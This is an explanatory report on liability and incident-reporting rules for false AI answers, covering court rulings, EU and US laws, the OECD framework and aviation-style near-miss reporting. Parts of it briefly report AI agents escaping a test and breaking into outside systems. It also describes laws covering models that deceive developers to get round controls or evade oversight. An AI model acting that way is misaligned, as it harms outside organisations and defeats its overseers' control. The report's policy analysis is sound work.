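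The court dismissed the claim in a ruling that became public in January 2026. It held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the developer, which had not authorised it. Sixth Tone reported that the court also classified the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault and actual harm. The court found that the developer had warned users about the limits of AI answers and taken technical measures to make them more reliable. The user had not shown that the wrong answer harmed him. Neither side appealed.

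The ruling fits China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, which require providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. A draft from April 2023 would have required the content itself to be true and accurate. The final text instead regulates what providers do to improve accuracy, much as the US purchasing rules moved from requiring truthfulness to requiring "reasonable efforts". The lawyer Ivy Liang describes the court's approach as a fault-based framework aligned with these rules.

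The Supreme People's Court has also made ordinary fault liability the default for harm involving AI, in a policy document that guides lower courts (IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*). A Chinese provider that gave no warnings and made no effort to reduce errors would have a weak defence under this test, at least against a user who had lost money.

A Canadian tribunal applied a similar test and ruled against Air Canada. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had paid more for his flight because he relied on the chatbot's answer. It did not accept that he should have checked the answer against another page of the airline's website.

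### What the three rulings have in common

| Ruling | Legal basis | Fault required | Weight of warnings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | German Civil Code, a company's right to its reputation | None, for an order to stop | Users' ability to check was no defence; the effect of a prominent warning remains open | Google must not repeat the statements |
| *Walters* | Georgia defamation law and the First Amendment | Negligence, and actual malice for a public figure | Helped show that the reader could not take the answer as fact | OpenAI won without a trial |
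| Hangzhou | Chinese tort law | Failure to take reasonable care | Counted as evidence of care | Claim dismissed |

The table makes Germany look stricter than it is. The Munich publishers wanted an order for Google to stop, and German law does not require fault for that. If they had asked for compensation, they would generally have had to prove at least negligence, as in Georgia and Hangzhou. Requiring less for an order to stop makes sense, because dropping a false statement is a small burden for the provider.

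Courts also have good reason to give a warning more weight when the person suing is the one who read it. The man in Hangzhou was a user, so the developer could warn him before he relied on the answer. The Munich publishers had no chance to heed a warning themselves and depended entirely on whether strangers did.

### What the EU's product liability rules will cover

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The Hangzhou court's distinction between a product and a service would therefore not protect a provider in Europe in the same way.

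No court has yet decided whether a chatbot's false answer counts as a defect. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and gives the content of an e-book as an example. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper defective. The tip had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a painkiller and a user was poisoned, the provider would cite this case and argue that the answer was only information. The user would argue that the defect lay in the software that produced it. The user's argument seems better, because a chatbot generates its own advice, while a newspaper prints advice that somebody else wrote.

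The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It leaves out purely financial loss, damage to reputation, breaches of privacy and discrimination, and only individuals can claim. It would not have helped the Munich publishers, Walters or the Air Canada customer. National laws like the one in the Munich case will therefore continue to govern most false statements.

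Where the directive does apply, courts will have to consider how a company presents its product, but according to its preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

### Whether liability produces better answers

The German cases support the view that liability makes companies handle errors better. Google gave the publishers a form and then asked for more information, and it refused the doctor outright. In both cases Google could have found the mistake by comparing a few paragraphs with their sources. It has more reason to do so now that a repeat could cost it €250,000. Liability also puts the cost on Google, which chose to publish the summaries, rather than on the publishers and the doctor, who could not prevent them.

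TCI Rechtsanwälte warns of the opposite effect, because the safest way for Google to avoid such cases would be to stop its AI from saying anything negative about people or companies. Someone who asked whether a suspicious email was a phishing attempt would then get no useful answer. The law does encourage this caution, since a company can sue over a false accusation, but a customer who loses money because the AI withheld a true warning will rarely have a claim. A dishonest firm that does run subscription traps could also exploit the law by sending Google the same letter as the Munich publishers, and Google would have to prove the accusation or remove it. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the Hangzhou court worried more broadly that strict liability could hinder innovation.

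A crude rule against unsupported answers could remove far more correct answers than wrong ones. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews running on Gemini 3, an earlier Google model, and found that 91% of the answers were correct. But the linked pages did not support 56% of those correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). If Google removed every answer that its links did not support, then for every 100 answers it would remove about 51 correct ones and at most nine wrong ones.

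This is a strong argument against making Google check everything, but the Munich and Aachen orders do not require that. They cover specific accusations that Google had left unchecked after a complaint. A duty to compare a damaging statement with its sources after the person or company it names has objected would affect a tiny share of answers. Google could still keep accusations that the sources support.

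Unlike a chatbot provider, Google can also leave out the summary and show only the links. The Munich judges thought a plain list of results would probably not have included the law firm's warning, because the warning did not mention the publishers.

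## Which AI errors must be reported to authorities

Reporting laws make a company tell an authority when its product harms someone, so that the authority can spot a pattern and step in. A court, by contrast, learns about an AI error only when someone sues over it, and the Munich publishers had to find Google's false summaries themselves. Aviation and medicine have had reporting laws for decades. The main reporting law for AI is Article 73 of the EU AI Act. It covers "serious incidents", but few false answers would meet its definition.

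Most reporting laws apply to an AI error only when it injures someone, if they apply at all. Suppose a hospital uses AI software that listens to consultations and drafts patients' records. A doctor tells a patient to stay on his usual dose of a blood thinner, which is 2 milligrams, but doesn't state the figure. The software invents one and writes 10. If a nurse notices and corrects the record, most reporting laws don't apply. They might apply to the same mistake if nobody notices it and the patient takes five times his dose and spends two weeks in hospital with internal bleeding.

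### What counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Commission was required to explain these terms by August 2025. It published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but it has apparently not published a final version. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that industry had criticised the Act for leaving many of the terms vague or undefined.

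The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that companies must report incidents or malfunctions, such as misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, only when they lead to one of the listed harms. A company would not have to report a wrong dose that a nurse caught before it harmed the patient.

The draft describes a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to perform as the provider has documented. An invented dose fits this description because the software isn't intended to make up doses. The patient's bleeding would also count as serious harm, since the draft's list includes any condition that requires a hospital stay.

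The error must also have caused the harm, or probably have caused it. Under the draft, the test is whether the harm would have happened without the error, and the link can run through a person. In one of the draft's examples, software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The doctor who signed the note without noticing the dose would therefore not break the link. The draft excludes harm that results from users' "unexpected errors", and a provider could argue that signing an unread note is one. That argument is weak, because a provider selling time-saving software to busy doctors can foresee that some will trust it too much.

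The reference to fundamental rights may not cover a false statement about one person, such as ChatGPT's false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and the GDPR's accuracy principle puts that right into practice. But the draft would limit reports to breaches that interfere significantly with Charter rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The draft is not entirely consistent, because its examples of indirect harm include a single person who loses a loan after an AI system wrongly rates them as unreliable.

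Ordinary financial loss is not on the list either. The draft describes harm to property as leaving things unusable or in need of repair, which does not fit the overpriced ticket that Air Canada's customer bought.

### Who reports, and how quickly

The provider reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national product safety regulator, in the country where the incident happened. *Article 73*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows at most 15 days from when the provider learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several EU countries. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

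A hospital that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the draft takes to mean within 24 hours. If the hospital can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. The 15-day reporting period can start when the hospital learns of the injury, so a hospital that delays may use up the provider's time to report.

The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. This requirement matters more for generative AI than for most products, because a provider can change a model's instructions within hours and may want to act that quickly. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must tell the Commission about the incident. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the public.

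Under the 2026 changes to the Act, some reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This applies when the same company developed both the system and its underlying model, or when the system belongs to a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both conditions, but OpenAI would have to report under Article 73 only if a version of ChatGPT counted as high-risk.

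### When the duty begins

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm Cooley puts medical devices in the later group.

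Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending text, shows no new date for it. But the reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed part contains both the article that decides which systems are high-risk and the hospital's duty to inform the provider. Article 73 will therefore probably have almost no effect until December 2027, although the amendment does not state this.

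Older systems may stay exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. The rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies often replace the models behind their AI products, so regulators will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change.

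### Why medical errors mostly fall under other laws

Even after 2028, Article 73 would not cover the patient's bleeding. A tool that only drafts notes is generally not a high-risk system. If the software also recommends doses, it is probably a medical device and may well be high-risk, but Article 73 would then require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The manufacturer reports physical injuries under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The Commission's examples of misread scans and wrongly reassuring risk scores illustrate the causal link well, but that software would usually be a medical device too, so those injuries would also be reported under that regulation.

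The older Medical Device Regulation is better suited to errors. It defines a serious incident as one that led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in health, so it covers some mistakes that a nurse catches in time. A manufacturer generally has 15 days to report, or ten after a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration.

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions. A manufacturer might therefore never learn about a device error that a nurse corrected.

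Whether a company must report an error depends largely on how it describes its product. A 2016 US law removed much administrative and record-keeping software from medical device regulation, and European law also considers the manufacturer's intended purpose. A company that sells its software as a note-taker may not have to report a dose the software invented, while a competitor that sells similar software as a prescribing aid must, even though the risk to the patient is the same.

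An ordinary factual error can be reportable under Article 73 of the AI Act in a few settings. For example, systems that prioritize emergency calls are high-risk under the Act. If such a system wrongly recorded that a caller's father was breathing normally, and he died because the ambulance came too late, the provider would have ten days to report the death.

### Rules for the most advanced models

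Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, agree to report serious harm to someone's health within 15 days, a death within ten, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and the disruption of critical infrastructure within two. This applies even if their model contributed to the harm only indirectly. If the hospital's note-taker runs on one of these models, the model's provider would probably have to report the patient's injury, even though the company that sold the note-taker would not.

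This result is surprising for rules that mainly target catastrophic risks, and it may turn out to be wrong. The Commission's draft notes that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so the term's meaning for models depends on the code and on separate Commission guidelines. The model's provider would also have to learn of the injury, but the hospital deals with a different company. The code suggests that signatories monitor sources such as news reports and make it easy for companies that build on their models to report problems.

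California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It makes developers of the largest models report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this results in death or injury
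- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The invented dose involves none of these actions. If the same fault injured 60 patients in one day, it would meet the casualty threshold but still not qualify, because the model would only have put a wrong number in a draft.

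New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed after vetoing the bill on accuracy notices, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought its definitions close to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report. Developers will have to report some deceptive behaviour by their models even when it has injured nobody, but they will not have to report a false answer that has put a patient in hospital.

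### The gaps in US federal law

No US federal law fills this gap. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that AI developers have no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some general laws can apply to AI companies, including state data breach laws and the FTC's ban on deceptive claims. Public companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

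The invented dose in the hospital example would not trigger any of the disclosure rules, because nobody broke into a computer, no data leaked, and one patient's injury is unlikely to matter to investors. The FTC can investigate a company, but this power does not require the company to report the error. NIST's advice to log and share incidents is voluntary.

A bill before Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight, as soon as they find it. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they are taking precautions under a "duty of care". As Merken and Scarcella describe them, the reporting bill concerns misbehaviour and would probably not cover a model that is simply wrong, but the duty of care might, since it concerns harm in general.

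Recent events explain the emphasis on rogue agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. In October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission had questioned the two companies. Rogue agents deserve this attention, but new reporting rules drafted around them will tend to leave out false answers.

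### The OECD's framework and monitor

The OECD uses a much broader definition. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. This covers injuries of any severity, harm to communities, and breaches of labour or intellectual property rights. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so, such as the dose that the nurse corrected, is an "AI hazard".

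Perset and colleagues built the reporting framework from 88 criteria they collected from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that supplied important information. Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the event, details of who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and the type of harm.

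A short form encourages people to report, but this one leaves out too much. Naming the AI system and its company is optional, so a valid report could describe an invented dose without identifying the AI note-taker. The person reporting can call the AI a direct cause or a contributing factor, but another choice combines "overreliance and intentional misuse". That choice would cover both a doctor who trusted a draft too much and a criminal who used AI to forge a prescription, and the report would distinguish them only if the person filing it explained the difference.

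The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* describes the scheme as non-binding. Its main use so far is in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which automatically finds and sorts events in the news. The monitor logged the Holmen case as an AI incident involving psychological harm and harm to Holmen's reputation and rights. The AI Act's definition differs enough that OpenAI would not have had to report the case under it.

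The monitor's entry also shows the limits of automatic sorting. The OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* asserts that the false story directly damaged Holmen's reputation, but there is no sign that it had spread before he complained. Several articles filed under the entry are about whether heavy use of ChatGPT makes people lonely, and one is about pupils who rely on AI for homework. The OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views. Anyone who counts its entries to measure how often AI makes harmful errors should check their contents.

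### The invented dose under each scheme

The table covers a hypothetical case in which the note-taker runs on one of the most powerful general-purpose models, its provider does business in both the EU and the United States, and all the postponed EU rules apply. The error would have been likely to cause serious injury if nobody had caught it.

| Scheme | The nurse catches the error | The error seriously injures the patient |
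|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: software only drafts notes | No report, because the system is not high-risk | No report, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: software is a high-risk medical device | No report | No report of the injury, which falls under device law |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, if the software is a device | Manufacturer reports, because the error might have caused serious harm | Manufacturer reports within 10 or 15 days |
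| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | No report | Model's provider probably reports within 15 days, if it finds out |
| US device rules, if the software is a device | Manufacturer reports within 30 days, if it finds out | Hospital tells the manufacturer within 10 working days; manufacturer tells the FDA within 30 days |
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report |
| New York's RAISE Act | No report | No report |
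| OECD framework | Anyone may report a hazard | Anyone may report a serious incident |

If the note-taker is not a medical device, nobody has to report the error that the nurse caught, and only the model's provider might have to report the injury. Hospitals have their own systems for recording mistakes, and some health authorities require them to report serious patient injuries. Those reports may reach people who know about drugs and nursing but cannot inspect the software.

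### How aviation learns from near misses

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics confidentially report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names, looks for patterns and warns the industry. The aviation regulator generally won't fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation the pilot reported within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

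The note-taker could fail in a similar way. Hospitals in Leeds and Lyon might both catch invented doses and correct the records, while a third hospital relies on the same software without having been warned. The staff who caught each error would think it was minor, but someone who saw all the reports together might notice that the software invents a number whenever a doctor refers to "the usual dose".

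A pilot usually knows when a plane has come too close to a mountain, but many users cannot tell when a chatbot has given them a false answer. Near-miss reporting for AI would therefore work best among professionals who routinely check its output, such as nurses, pharmacists and lawyers.

In *AI Incidents*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2025) favour a system with three reporting channels. Companies would have to report some incidents, organisations could choose to report others, and members of the public could report what happened to them. A nurse could then report a near miss even if her hospital and the software company had no duty to report it.

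### Flaw reports and published error rates

Outside researchers can find errors before anyone comes close to harm. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting these errors, modelled on how software companies handle security holes. Researchers would describe a flaw in a standard form and follow agreed rules while testing. AI companies would accept reports about a wide range of problems and promise not to sue or ban researchers who acted in good faith. A central body would pass each report to every company whose product might have the same flaw.

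The central body is the most valuable part for factual errors because different products often run on the same model. If a researcher finds that one AI note-taker invents doses when the sound cuts out, others using that model may do so as well. The promise of protection for researchers also matters because many companies' terms of use restrict testing. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had to get past Bing's defences against automated access to ask it about elections.

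Regulators cannot tell how common an error is from reports of flaws or near misses. Suppose the note-taker records 100,000 doses a month and invents 100 of them. Staff catch 95, five reach patients, and one causes a serious injury. A law that covers only serious harm would produce one report. A near-miss rule might produce 30 or 60, depending on how many people fill in the form. If pharmacists instead compared 10,000 randomly chosen doses with the recordings, they would find about ten invented ones, and the company could publish a rate of roughly one in 1,000.

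A published rate would help a hospital choose between products. The company would need to publish the test and the denominator with it, as Texas required of Pieces when Pieces advertised a rate. But a rate can hide a dangerous pattern. All 100 inventions might come from one clinic with poor microphones, so regulators would still need individual reports to find the cause.

### Objections to wider reporting

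The most practical worry is that regulators would receive too many reports that require no action, so a duty to report every false answer would plainly fail. The Commission gives this as a reason for its narrow reading of the AI Act.

Medical device law already offers a workable threshold. A company would have to report an error that was caught in time only if it would probably have caused death or serious injury otherwise. For example, the company would have to report a blood thinner dose five times the right amount, but not a misspelt street name. For lesser errors, AI regulators could copy two device rules. The EU requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of such errors, and the FDA lets many manufacturers send quarterly summaries of similar malfunctions.

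Causes are often unclear as well. The wrong dose might come from the model, a bad microphone or a doctor who edited the draft. Under Article 73, a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused the harm is enough to require a report, and the first report can be incomplete. Investigators could usually find the cause if the hospital kept the recording, the software's draft and the signed note, so a rule about keeping records would help more than a stricter test of causation.

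Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them in court. Under the Commission's reporting template for the most advanced models, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The FDA has a similar rule, and California exempts developers' incident reports from public-records requests. None of these measures goes as far as aviation's protection from penalties.

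Giving AI companies full immunity would be a mistake. Aviation protects individuals who admit to accidental errors, whereas an AI company profits from its product and can change it. A fairer rule would stop claimants from using the report itself as proof of fault but leave the recording, the draft and the signed note available to them. The injured patient could still sue, and the company would lose little by reporting. Nurses and other individuals who report errors have a better claim to protection like that of pilots, because they may fear for their jobs.

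Patient records are also private, as are most conversations with chatbots. To understand an invented dose, a regulator needs to know the drug, the correct and invented doses, the software version and the words that led to the mistake, but rarely the patient's name. Removing names doesn't always protect privacy, since neighbours could have recognised Holmen from the true details in ChatGPT's story. The authority could keep such details confidential and publish only a summary.

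When reports are confidential, a regulator may know about a dangerous error before the people it affects do. For this reason, the attorneys general asked AI companies to notify users directly. In the hospital, the duty to tell patients would most naturally fall on the doctors, who know which patients take the drug.
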